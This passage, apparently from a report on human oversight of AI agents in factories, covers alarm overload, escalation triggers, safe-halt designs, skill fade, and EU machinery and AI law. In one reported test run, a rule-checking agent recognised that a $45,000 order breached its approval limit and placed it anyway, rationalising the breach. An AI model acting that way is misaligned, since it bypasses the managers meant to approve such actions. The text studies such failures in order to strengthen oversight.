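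Novelty detection applies anomaly detection to the agent's decisions. It does not use the agent's confidence, so it can catch cases where the agent is confidently wrong because it has never encountered anything similar. How well it works depends largely on whether it checks readings together. A fan's power use falls roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan that draws 30 kilowatts at full speed should draw about 15 at 80 per cent. A detector that checked power and speed separately would miss a fan drawing 30 kilowatts at 80 per cent speed, because each reading is common by itself. Like any form of anomaly detection, novelty detection will still escalate harmless new situations and miss failures that leave the readings looking familiar.

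Disagreement between models is another warning sign. The plant could have two models propose a fan speed and ask the engineer if the proposals differ by more than 5 percentage points. This check adds little if both models were trained on the same data or rely on the same faulty probe. Running one model several times is cheaper, and it reveals decisions that depend on chance variation in the output. But a misleadingly worded request may well mislead the model on every run, and the identical wrong answers would look like strong agreement.

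Fixed limits are the easiest trigger to test. A program that sends every order above €10,000 to a human buyer will do so however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. But it can't detect a dangerous action within the limit. For example, five orders of €9,000 would pass unless a second limit covered their total, such as a weekly cap per supplier.

Because each signal misses different cases, a plant might ask a person whenever any of the four fires, but the needless requests then add up. If each signal fires needlessly on 2 per cent of 300 daily decisions, independently of the others, people who also have other work will be interrupted needlessly about 23 times a day.

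### How many alarms and requests people can handle

Process plants have long overloaded their operators with alarms. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that chemical plants commonly have thousands of alarms a day, and that operators miss or ignore some when the rate is too high.

The usual benchmarks for alarm load come from an American standard, ISA-18.2, and a British guide, EEMUA 191. The current edition of the standard is *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and a committee at the International Society of Automation (ISA) has since begun revising it. The guide, *Alarm Systems*, is in its fourth edition (2024) and is published by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to Emerson, which makes control systems, both publications say one operator can manage a long-term average of at most 12 new alarms an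 hour, or 288 a day. Emerson's summary doesn't specify the fourth edition, so a plant should check the figure in that edition before writing it into a contract.

The number is also less firmly established than it looks, because it rests largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. Chemical Engineering cautions that such targets still need more research into how operators perform.

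The detector described earlier raises 240 false alarms a day, or an average of ten an hour. This is within the benchmark but would leave room for only two other alarms an hour. If the detector checks all 1,000 machines on the hour, an average of ten false alarms would arrive at once. exida, a safety consultancy, gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. By that measure, the operator would face a flood in about half of all hours. Spreading the checks across the hour would remove most of these floods without changing the detector.

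The benchmark also applies to control-room operators, who can handle many alarms from their chairs, not to technicians who have to visit each machine. Approval requests take longer than ordinary alarms too. If the process engineer spends five minutes on each request, 12 an hour would fill the entire day, so a sensible limit for approvals is much lower.

Some messages don't need to reach the operator. EEMUA's guide separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts, and in 2023 ISA published a technical report on notifications for people in other roles. The maintenance agent can put an inspection request in the planner's queue instead of sounding a buzzer in the control room. EEMUA also covers ways to stop alarms from repeating, such as a deadband. An alarm that starts at 2.8 mm/s might clear only below 2.6, so a fan that hovers around the limit sets it off once instead of repeatedly. Similarly,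 once the engineer has refused a fan speed, the agent shouldn't propose it again until something relevant has changed.

Overload raises the threshold for asking, because an engineer with too many requests spends less time on each and lets more wrong actions through. If *q* rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the threshold for the €50,000 batch rises from 1.4 to 5.4 per cent, and many of the requests that caused the overload are no longer worth making.

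When there are more requests than the engineer has time to review, the plant can rank them by how much each review is expected to save, which is (*p* − *q*)*L* − *c*. With *q* back at 1 per cent, reviewing a 3 per cent risk to a €50,000 batch saves an expected €800, while reviewing a 10 per cent risk to a €5,000 batch saves €250. The engineer should review the more valuable batch first, even though the agent is less likely to be wrong about it. Requests the engineer cannot get to should go to the fallback.

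### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known case of alarm overload is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning. Over the next five hours, operators tried to bring it back to normal while liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

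According to the official investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. At the benchmark rate of 12 an hour, one operator would have received about two in that time. Even if the operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

The refinery accident happened before Industry 4.0 and involved no AI agent, but it is evidence about the people who handle alarms. An operator can attend to only so many messages, and that limit is the same whether the messages come from a pressure switch or a language model. An agent that escalates whenever it is unsure will tend to do so during a disturbance, when other alarms are also most frequent.

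Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. It criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A program that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have detected the blockage despite the false valve signal and automatically cut off the feed before anyone had worked out the cause. This is a reason for the example plant to decide in advance which conditions end a batch, so that nobody has to make that choice for the first time during a flood of alarms.

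### A safe-halt path

Nowaczyk's book chapter includes a design for an agent that stops when it can't justify an action. The example agent diagnoses faults in the electric power systems of autonomous service vehicles. When a vehicle reports overheating, a language model proposes a cause, such as recent fast charging in hot weather, and a series of steps. A separate verifier compares the proposal with known failure modes and company policy. An execution gateway checks the format and values of each command and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a safety supervisor, also software, authorises a reversible reduction in the vehicle's power and opens an urgent ticket.

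The supervisor triggers the safe-halt path if any check fails, whether because a command has the wrong format, data are missing or the evidence conflicts. The agent then takes no physical action, gives a short explanation and escalates to a person immediately. When uncertainty is high, the supervisor can also restrict the agent to a conservative default, such as monitoring only or reducing power only. The system logs every step so that engineers can replay the episode.

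The design's main strength is that the language model doesn't decide when to stop. A model that is confidently wrong about the cause can still fail the format check or the simulation. But Nowaczyk offers the design as an illustration and reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence of how often the path would trigger or fail to trigger.

"No physical action" also halts only the agent. The overheated battery may keep heating up, and a load of red-hot steel halfway into an oil tank stays dangerous when the lift stops. A plant that copied the design would therefore have to choose a safe default for each stage of a process. An agent that halted for every missing reading would also escalate every decision about the example plant's oldest mill, which has no vibration sensor. To avoid this, the engineers would have to list which data each decision needs.

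### An agent that checks the rules before it acts

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) instead have the language model decide whether to escalate. Before each important action, software inserts the relevant rules into the model's instructions. The rules come in four layers: those for all agents, the workflow, the particular agent, and temporary situations such as a supply disruption. The model writes out its planned action, compares it with the rules, and then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates. It should escalate if a rule forbids the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if it can't tell whether the action is allowed. Its message to the manager contains the planned action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the model's reasoning.

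The researchers tested this on a system of four agents that handle forecasting, purchasing, suppliers and stock for supermarket chains. They ran four scripted scenarios ten times each, with different wording.

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submit an order for $45,000 | Escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Switch to a verified one | 9 of 10 |
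| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 |

Bandara and colleagues report 95 per cent accuracy, no false escalations and an average delay of 0.65 seconds per action. They conclude that managers hear from the system only when they need to. But they don't report the share of necessary escalations that the system missed, which matters more for safety. The system missed one of the 20 runs that needed a person, a $45,000 order that was more than four times the limit for orders without a manager's approval.

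With so few runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 per cent. No false escalations occurred, but only 20 runs could have produced one, so the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Half of those 20 runs involved nothing riskier than reading sales data.

The rules also made false escalations unlikely. One rule requires human confirmation for every purchase order, whatever its size, so escalating any order would have counted as correct. None of the scenarios involved a small routine order. Under this rule, a supermarket chain that places 500 orders a day would send its managers 500 requests a day, and all of them would count as justified in the study.

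In the missed run, the model retrieved the correct rules and identified the conflict with them, but still reached the wrong decision. Bandara and colleagues compare this to a person rationalising a breach. They argue that rules inside an agent's reasoning work better than an external filter, but they didn't test a filter on the same scenarios. A one-line program that compared the amount with $10,000 would have caught the $45,000 order in all ten runs. The researchers recommend adding such a layer where a wrong decision is unacceptable. The model's reasoning is more useful where a numerical check can't decide the matter, such as judging whether an unfamiliar request amounts to changing a supplier.

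A factory considering either design should ask for the miss rate and measure it on its own decisions. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent test cases without a miss to show that an agent misses fewer than 1 per cent of necessary escalations. Engineers can write such cases and run them against a simulated plant in a few hours. The cases should include awkward wording, stale readings and an approver who doesn't reply.

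## Human oversight and legal responsibility

An agent can escalate every decision it should and still cause harm if the person who receives the request can't do anything useful with it. For oversight to be real, four conditions have to hold:

- visibility: the person can find out what the agent is doing and what state the machine is in;
- competence: the person can tell a good decision from a bad one;
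- authority: the person may overrule the agent, and won't suffer for a reasonable decision to stop;
- time: the person can act before the harm happens.

Unless all four conditions hold at the same time, the oversight is only nominal. If each held on 90 per cent of nights, independently of the others, all four would hold on only about 66 per cent.

### One supervisor on the night shift

Suppose the example plant runs overnight with one supervisor, a former mill operator. At 02:00 a furnace's temperature probe reading again differs from the estimate based on the heaters' power use, and somebody has about 20 minutes to decide whether to continue the batch.

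| Condition | What happens at 02:00 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The supervisor is at the mills, and the handheld shows an alert but neither temperature | Send both temperatures and the time remaining |
| Competence | The supervisor knows milling but not heat treatment | A short decision rule from the process engineer, and practice in using it |
| Authority | Only the process engineer may end a batch, and the engineer is asleep | Written permission for the supervisor to end a batch at night |
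| Time | The walk to the furnace takes five of the 20 minutes | An automatic default if nobody decides in time |

The plant's organisation chart would list this furnace as supervised, but the supervisor can do little except telephone the engineer. The supervisor's lack of authority costs the least to fix, but a manager can easily undo the fix by demanding a justification for every abandoned batch the next morning. A supervisor who faces that demand will soon learn to let the agent carry on.

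### How many machines one person can supervise

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues studied how many robots one person can control. Their estimate, called fan-out, is

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If each of the plant's machines runs for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to ten others while one runs, and can therefore oversee 11 machines in total.

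This is an upper limit because it requires the supervisor to work all night without a break. If walking to each machine takes two minutes, the interaction time rises to five minutes and the fan-out falls to seven.

The formula also assumes that the machines need help at different times. A shared fault, such as a bad model update, can make all 11 need help at once. If each takes three minutes to fix, the last machine waits half an hour before the supervisor gets to it. If each must be fixed within 20 minutes to avoid ruining its work, the supervisor can fix only six of the 11 in time.

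Better agents would make this problem worse. If an improvement extended the neglect time to five hours, the fan-out would rise to 101 machines per supervisor, and a manager might well assign that many. But when a fault affects all the machines at once, the supervisor can still save only six. For machines that can fail together, the plant should therefore divide the time before harm by the interaction time, which gives six machines per person here. It can assign more only if the extra machines have a fallback that works without a person.

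### Skills that fade without use

Even a supervisor with enough time may have lost the skill to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, set out the reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the parts they couldn't automate, and also expect the operator to check the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this division of work defeats itself:

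- Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years becomes an inexperienced one.
- The operator has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than a normal day.
- Good decisions depend on knowing what the process has been doing, and an operator builds up that knowledge by controlling it. Someone who arrives in the middle of a fault has to begin without it.
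- People can't watch for rare events on a quiet display for much more than half an hour before their attention lapses.

The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Automated plants of the time, Bainbridge also pointed out, relied on people who had once run them by hand, but the example plant's next supervisor may never have run a furnace.

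Her description still fits. *A Survey on Human Machine Interaction in Industry 4.0* (Krupitzer, Lesch and colleagues, 2020) describes an operator whose responsibility moves from full control to partial control and supervision.

Some of the clearest recent measurements of skill loss come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

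Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when a supposed AI suggested it, but only about 20 per cent when the AI suggested a wrong one. The most experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Experience gave some protection, so it would be worrying if automation left fewer people with experience.

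Neither study shows how large the effect is in factories. The inspectors in the Siemens experiment could check a picture of each circuit board, but a supervisor can't look inside a hot furnace, so is probably more likely to defer to the agent.

A plant can test its human oversight with its own staff. Engineers could add 20 deliberately wrong proposals to a year's approval requests and count how many the supervisor rejects. Software would block any that the supervisor approved. The night crew could also run one batch a month without the energy agent, which would waste some electricity but show whether anyone still knows how.

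### Industry 5.0 and human error

Loss of skill is one reason to keep workers central to production, as the Industry 5.0 programme proposes. The European Commission took up the label in 2021 for industry that is human-centred, sustainable and resilient. A human-centred plant adapts the technology to its workers' needs instead of training them to fit the technology. The argument for this is partly about welfare and partly about safety, because workers notice things that nobody thought to measure. No sensor detects the film that the new cleaning fluid leaves on the steel, but somebody handling the gears might feel it.

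The usual objection to human oversight is that people also cause errors, as they did at Milford Haven when they tried to keep a unit running that they should have shut down. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a supervisor reviews them all. The supervisor corrects 60 of the wrong decisions but also overturns 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 right ones. The plant ends up with 238 wrong decisions instead of 100. To reduce the total, the supervisor would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the right decisions.

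However, the count gives every error equal weight. If a needless intervention wastes €30 of electricity by running the fans at full speed, 198 of them cost about €6,000. If each wrong decision would have ruined a €50,000 batch, the 60 that the supervisor caught would have cost €3 million. The case for human control is therefore strong where a mistaken intervention costs little, but weak where the intervention can itself injure someone. For that reason, no supervisor should be able to override a light curtain to keep production going.

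Some human-centred rules are already part of machinery law. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress. They must consider principles such as avoiding a work rate set by the machine and avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Watching 11 quiet machines all night fits badly with the second principle. But the duty falls on whoever designs the machine, and the plant decides how many machines one person watches.

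### International guidance on AI in operational technology

The advice on fallback thresholds mentioned earlier comes from guidance for critical infrastructure that CISA and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, published with seven other agencies in December 2025. A gear factory may not count as critical infrastructure, but the equipment is similar. The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI: learn how it can fail, train staff and make sure that developers built it securely.
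2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: decide whether the plant needs AI at all, protect its data and question its vendors.
3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks: assign responsibilities, test on non-production equipment first and audit regularly.
4. Embed safety and security practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems: involve people in decisions, keep logs and plan for failure. (Elsewhere in the guidance, the title of this principle refers to oversight and failsafe practices.)

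The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend intervention points triggered by safety thresholds or a second sensor.

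Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is the less dependable fallback, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills staff need for it. In the example plant, one supervisor couldn't run 11 machines by hand anyway, so the real fallback is the PLCs. As a practical way to preserve some skill, the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can hear and feel.

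The agencies state that their advice creates no legal obligations. The advice also leaves open who is responsible when a manufacturer, an integrator, a model supplier and a night supervisor are all involved. In Europe, several laws divide that responsibility among them.

### Machinery and the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose, such as managing workers, is listed in Annex III.

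Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws concerned. For products under Section A, the Act's duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, the duties reach manufacturers mainly through the product law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

Only the AI Act's classification rule and a few supporting articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must add many of the Act's other requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislature. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. In the table, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the company that uses it.

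| AI Act duty that no longer applies directly | Who would have had it | Must the delegated acts reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, good data, documentation, logging, instructions, design for human oversight, accuracy and security (Articles 8 to 15) | Provider | Yes |
| Quality management and keeping logs (Articles 17 and 19) | Provider | Yes |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider | Yes |
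| Cooperation between a provider and its suppliers (Article 25) | Provider and suppliers | Not listed |
| Competent oversight, monitoring in use and informing workers (Article 26) | Deployer | Not listed |

No existing protection for machinery was lost, because these duties were not due to apply to products until August 2027. The last row matters most for the night shift. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Machinery Regulation mainly governs what manufacturers put on the market or into service, so a staffing rule would not fit well in its technical annex.

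The plant still has duties under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, which requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work. But an inspector would have to infer the requirement for a competent overseer from that general duty, whereas Article 26 states that requirement explicitly.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, quality control or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The plant's energy agent optimises performance, but it can also drive a furnace to its temperature limit. Whether its failure would endanger anyone may depend on whether the over-temperature cut-off is assumed to work, and the definition doesn't specify which assumption to make.

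The answer to that question rarely settles whether AI in machinery is high-risk, because the product must also require an independent assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, this assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An AI camera that stops a robot could therefore be high-risk, while the plant's three agents would probably not be, at least as products.

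### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers will have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* from DGUV, the association of Germany's accident insurers. From then until August 2028, machinery with AI may have to meet the regulation's requirements without the AI Act's additions.

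The European Union already included several rules for self-evolving machines in the 2023 text:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the ways in which the machine is meant to evolve, as far as they are foreseeable at sale.
- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
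- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it remains safe.
- A software-based safety system must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

Another rule requires the manufacturer of machines that work together as a unit to assess the risks from their interaction, which testing agents one at a time misses. The rule concerns health and safety, so it wouldn't cover the missed shipment of shafts.

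Legally, the records of safety decisions exist only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A plant that wants to know why its robot stopped late should therefore negotiate access to the records when it buys the machine, or keep its own log.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. A camera with a fixed model would escape the compulsory assessment if the term covers only models that keep learning after sale, even though the camera learned to recognise people through training rather than from written rules. Many ordinary vision systems would need the assessment if the term covers every trained model. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports in its *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* that manufacturers complain the meaning has not been finally clarified. It also notes that the Commission has consulted on related questions.

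A plant can also legally become a manufacturer if it makes a substantial modification to a machine. This means a physical or digital change that the original maker didn't foresee, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Suppose the plant connects its scheduling agent to a robot and lets the agent raise the arm's speed. The robot then takes longer to stop, and the cell needs an additional scanner wired into its safety controls. The plant may now have to carry out the risk assessment and declare the robot cell safe itself. Before connecting an agent to any machine, the plant should check whether the maker's instructions allow for that.

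### Software that manages workers

The transfer of machinery to Section B doesn't affect systems that are high-risk because of Annex III. The annex includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Under the Omnibus, the duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though special rules apply to public authorities.

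The example plant's scheduling agent assigns jobs to mills, a use that isn't on the high-risk list. If the plant extended it to give urgent jobs to the technicians who had worked fastest in the past month, the agent would probably become high-risk. The plant would then have to assign a competent person with authority to oversee it, and inform the workers and their representatives before using it. EU law would set more explicit oversight duties for the plant's use of software that ranks technicians than for its use of an AI camera that protects them from a robot.

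A plant that checks its human oversight can end up monitoring its supervisors. For example, it might log how long the night supervisor takes to answer each request, to check that he or she has enough time. An AI system that used this log to score supervisors could fall under Annex III. Supervisors who knew that the plant was scoring them on speed would also have a reason to approve requests quickly, which would undermine the oversight. A plant can avoid both problems by using the log to set the number of machines per person and keeping it out of performance reviews.

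The 1989 framework directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives, not just inform them, about the safety and health consequences of introducing new technology. German law goes further by giving works councils a right of co-determination over technical equipment intended to monitor behavior or performance, so an employer generally can't introduce such equipment without their agreement or an arbitration decision. Consultation is also useful in practice because the supervisor knows things the agent's supplier doesn't, such as how long the walk to the furnace takes and which alarms people already ignore.

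### The argument over double regulation

Manufacturers objected to having two laws for one machine. Under the original arrangement, a robot with an AI camera would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, each with its own text, standards and guidance. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change is intended to avoid this duplication. In principle, a manufacturer won't need one conformity assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine.

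Industry groups make the same complaint about other laws. *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool makers' association CECIMO, warns that manufacturers may interpret some safety requirements differently because these have to align with other new regulations. According to IBF Solutions, four industry associations first asked to postpone the AI rules in the Machinery Regulation by at least 24 months, then dropped that request in early 2026 but kept one about cybersecurity. They put the cost of complying with the cybersecurity rules, not the AI rules, at more than €1 million per platform architecture. That figure comes from companies that want a delay.

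It is debatable how much the AI Act duplicated product law, and the European Union's recitals to the Omnibus give two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Recital 37 describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, and cites articles that already let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. Recital 42 justifies moving machinery by saying that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". Manufacturers could reply that, even if they are allowed to combine the paperwork, the assessors under each law may not accept it.

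Consumer groups object to sector-by-sector rules for AI because people's protection then depends on which product law applies. Machinery law covers robot lawnmowers as well as furnaces, and the owner of a mower has no safety engineer. Under the new arrangement, that owner also depends on delegated acts that could be weaker than the articles they replace. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on the acts' precise content.

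Trade unions also opposed the postponement that industry wanted. According to IBF Solutions, the European Trade Union Confederation argued in November 2025 that delaying independent assessment would leave more unsafe machines on the market, and that companies unwilling to prepare for the cybersecurity rules wouldn't do so if they had more time.

A single assessment is a real saving if the delegated acts are thorough. The more serious loss is that of the two duties marked "not listed" in the table, the supplier's duty to cooperate and the plant's duty to provide a competent overseer. Neither is about assessing a product, so the Commission could write excellent technical requirements and still leave both out.

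### Who is liable for a faulty decision

Suppose an integrator, the company that connects the plant's systems, lets the scheduling agent change the trolleys' speed limit. One night the agent raises the limit from 1 to 1.5 metres per second to catch up with late orders. The scanner's detection zone stays the same size, and a trolley hits a technician.

The main European law on claims for defective products is about to change. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the new directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after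 sale.

| Party | Part in the accident | Likely position under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley maker | Sold a trolley whose speed could rise without the scanner's zone growing | Liable if this made the trolley defective, but may argue that the integrator changed it outside the maker's control |
| Integrator | Gave the agent access to the speed limit | Liable as a manufacturer if this was a substantial modification |
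| Model supplier | Supplied the language model behind the agent | Liable only if the model was a defective component that made the product defective |
| Plant operator | Approved the arrangement and ran the night shift | Usually outside the directive, unless its own engineers made the modification |

The model supplier has the strongest defence. Raising the speed was a sensible way to catch up with late orders, and the model's instructions did not mention a scanner. The integrator and the plant made the error when they chose to let the agent change the speed at all.

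If several parties are liable, the technician can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In most cases, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Suppliers of language-model agents may try this defence, since verifying such agents remains an open research problem. It wouldn't work for the plant's accident, because an engineer could have predicted the result with the stopping-distance formula.

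The plant's own liability mostly depends on national law. In Germany, statutory accident insurance compensates an injured worker, who generally can't sue the employer unless the employer caused the accident intentionally. The insurer may then try to recover its costs from the manufacturers, or from an employer who was grossly negligent.

A faulty decision can also make the plant liable as a manufacturer. If the energy agent sets fan speeds that leave a batch of gears soft, and one breaks in a vehicle and injures the driver, the driver can claim against the plant, even if everyone there followed the agent's instructions correctly. If the plant finds the soft gears before selling them, it can't use the directive to recover their value, because only people, not companies, can claim under it. It has to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier.

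Contracts therefore have to allocate much of the responsibility. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why this is difficult. A model's developer knows its limitations but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the use but may not know the limitations. The companies in between adapt the model and may create risks that only appear when all the components run together. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give the others a share that reflects what they knew and could control. They studied online platforms, data protection, finance and the AI Act, not machinery, but knowledge was divided in the same way in the trolley accident.

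Article 25 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring a provider of high-risk AI and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This is one of the duties the delegated acts needn't reflect. Suppliers of general-purpose models must still document them for companies that build on them, but that documentation can't describe a particular trolley.

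The plant's contracts should therefore ask suppliers to disclose known failure modes, as well as to give notice of model updates and provide the records the plant needs from any outside company's agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that operators keep control over switching AI features on and off. A small plant may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large model supplier and would then have to seek them from the integrator.

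### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines. OSHA relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines and cutting the power before maintenance, and on an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Voluntary industry standards supply much of the technical detail. An injured worker normally receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer for negligence, but can sue the machine's maker under state product liability law. American companies therefore face fewer requirements before they install an agent, and more of the pressure on their suppliers comes from the prospect of lawsuits.

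China actively promotes industrial agents while applying general laws on product quality and workplace safety. Its Work Safety Law makes the head of an enterprise primarily responsible for its safety, so it is clearer than under the EU rules who must answer to the authorities after an accident. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover an agent that a factory uses only internally.

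## Whether the smart factory is a distinct setting for AI governance

The United States and China govern factory agents mostly through general laws, while the European Union gives machinery rules of its own. Which approach makes more sense depends partly on whether a smart factory poses problems that other settings don't. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Smart factories combine mixed assets, interacting agents, rare failures and physical action.
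2. This combination changes what explanation, escalation and oversight have to do.
3. Other settings lack the combination.
4. Therefore, factories need AI governance of their own.

The description in the first step fits the example plant, but not a plant whose only agent writes reports. It will fit more factories if agents that coordinate several processes (Level 4 on Ren and colleagues' scale) become common.

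The claim that the combination of features matters is well supported, because the features make one another worse. Rare failures are a problem even with one type of machine, and a floor with several types has even fewer examples for each. The energy agent could hide a worn bearing only because it shared a physical process with the maintenance agent.

However, many of the resulting requirements aren't unique to factories. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) holds that a system should abstain or escalate when nobody can show that its output is valid, and that operators, engineers and regulators need different explanations. A hospital's AI should also refer an unfamiliar scan to a doctor, and doctors and regulators need different explanations there too. The argument that factories are a distinct setting therefore depends mainly on whether other settings lack the combination.

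### The case for a difference

Zhang lists research problems that take a specific form in manufacturing, so solving them for web agents wouldn't solve them for industrial ones. One is precision. In a benchmark Zhang cites, a leading robot-control model succeeded at about 60 per cent of simple grasping tasks after industrial fine-tuning and misplaced objects by up to 2.2 centimetres, while injection moulding works to thousandths of a millimetre. The list also includes guaranteed reaction times, safety certification, and ways for a line manager to oversee an agent whose reasoning is open-ended.

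This distinguishes factories from websites, but other physical systems have some of the same requirements. A surgical robot also needs precision, and a power grid also needs guaranteed reaction times. Zhang mentions that engineers have begun to use statistical safety arguments for autonomous vehicles, so even the certification problem is not unique to factories.

*Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) gives a more practical list. Industrial hardware runs for 10 to 40 years, each customer's system is slightly different, data are scarce and unlabelled, and a malfunction can cause major economic or environmental damage. All of this applies to the gear factory, but it would apply equally to a power station or a waterworks.

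### Six settings compared

The table compares the factory with five other settings. Most entries are judgements based on ordinary practice in each field rather than measurements, and there is variation within each setting.

| | Smart factory | Road vehicles | Hospitals | Financial trading | Power grid | Office software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of equipment | High | Moderate in one maker's fleet, but roads vary | High, and patients vary too | Fairly low | High | Fairly low |
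| Coupling between agents | Strong, through the process | Moderate, through traffic | Moderate, through patients and records | Strong, through prices | Very strong, through frequency and voltage | Usually weak, through shared files and accounts |
| Serious failures | Rare | Rare per mile | Fairly common | Rare | Rare | Rare, with many small errors |
| Time to react | Milliseconds to days | About a second | Seconds to days | Microseconds to minutes | Milliseconds to minutes | Seconds to days |
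| Reversibility | Schedules yes, ruined parts and injuries no | Crashes no | Some treatments | Trades seldom, though money can compensate | Supply yes, damage no | Often, but not sent payments |
| Who is exposed | Mostly workers, later customers | The public | Patients and staff | Investors, sometimes the economy | Almost everyone, and line workers | Users, customers and other companies |
| Safety institutions | Machinery law, functional safety | Vehicle certification | Device approval, licensed staff | Model-risk rules, trading halts | Grid codes, reliability standards | General law, company IT controls |

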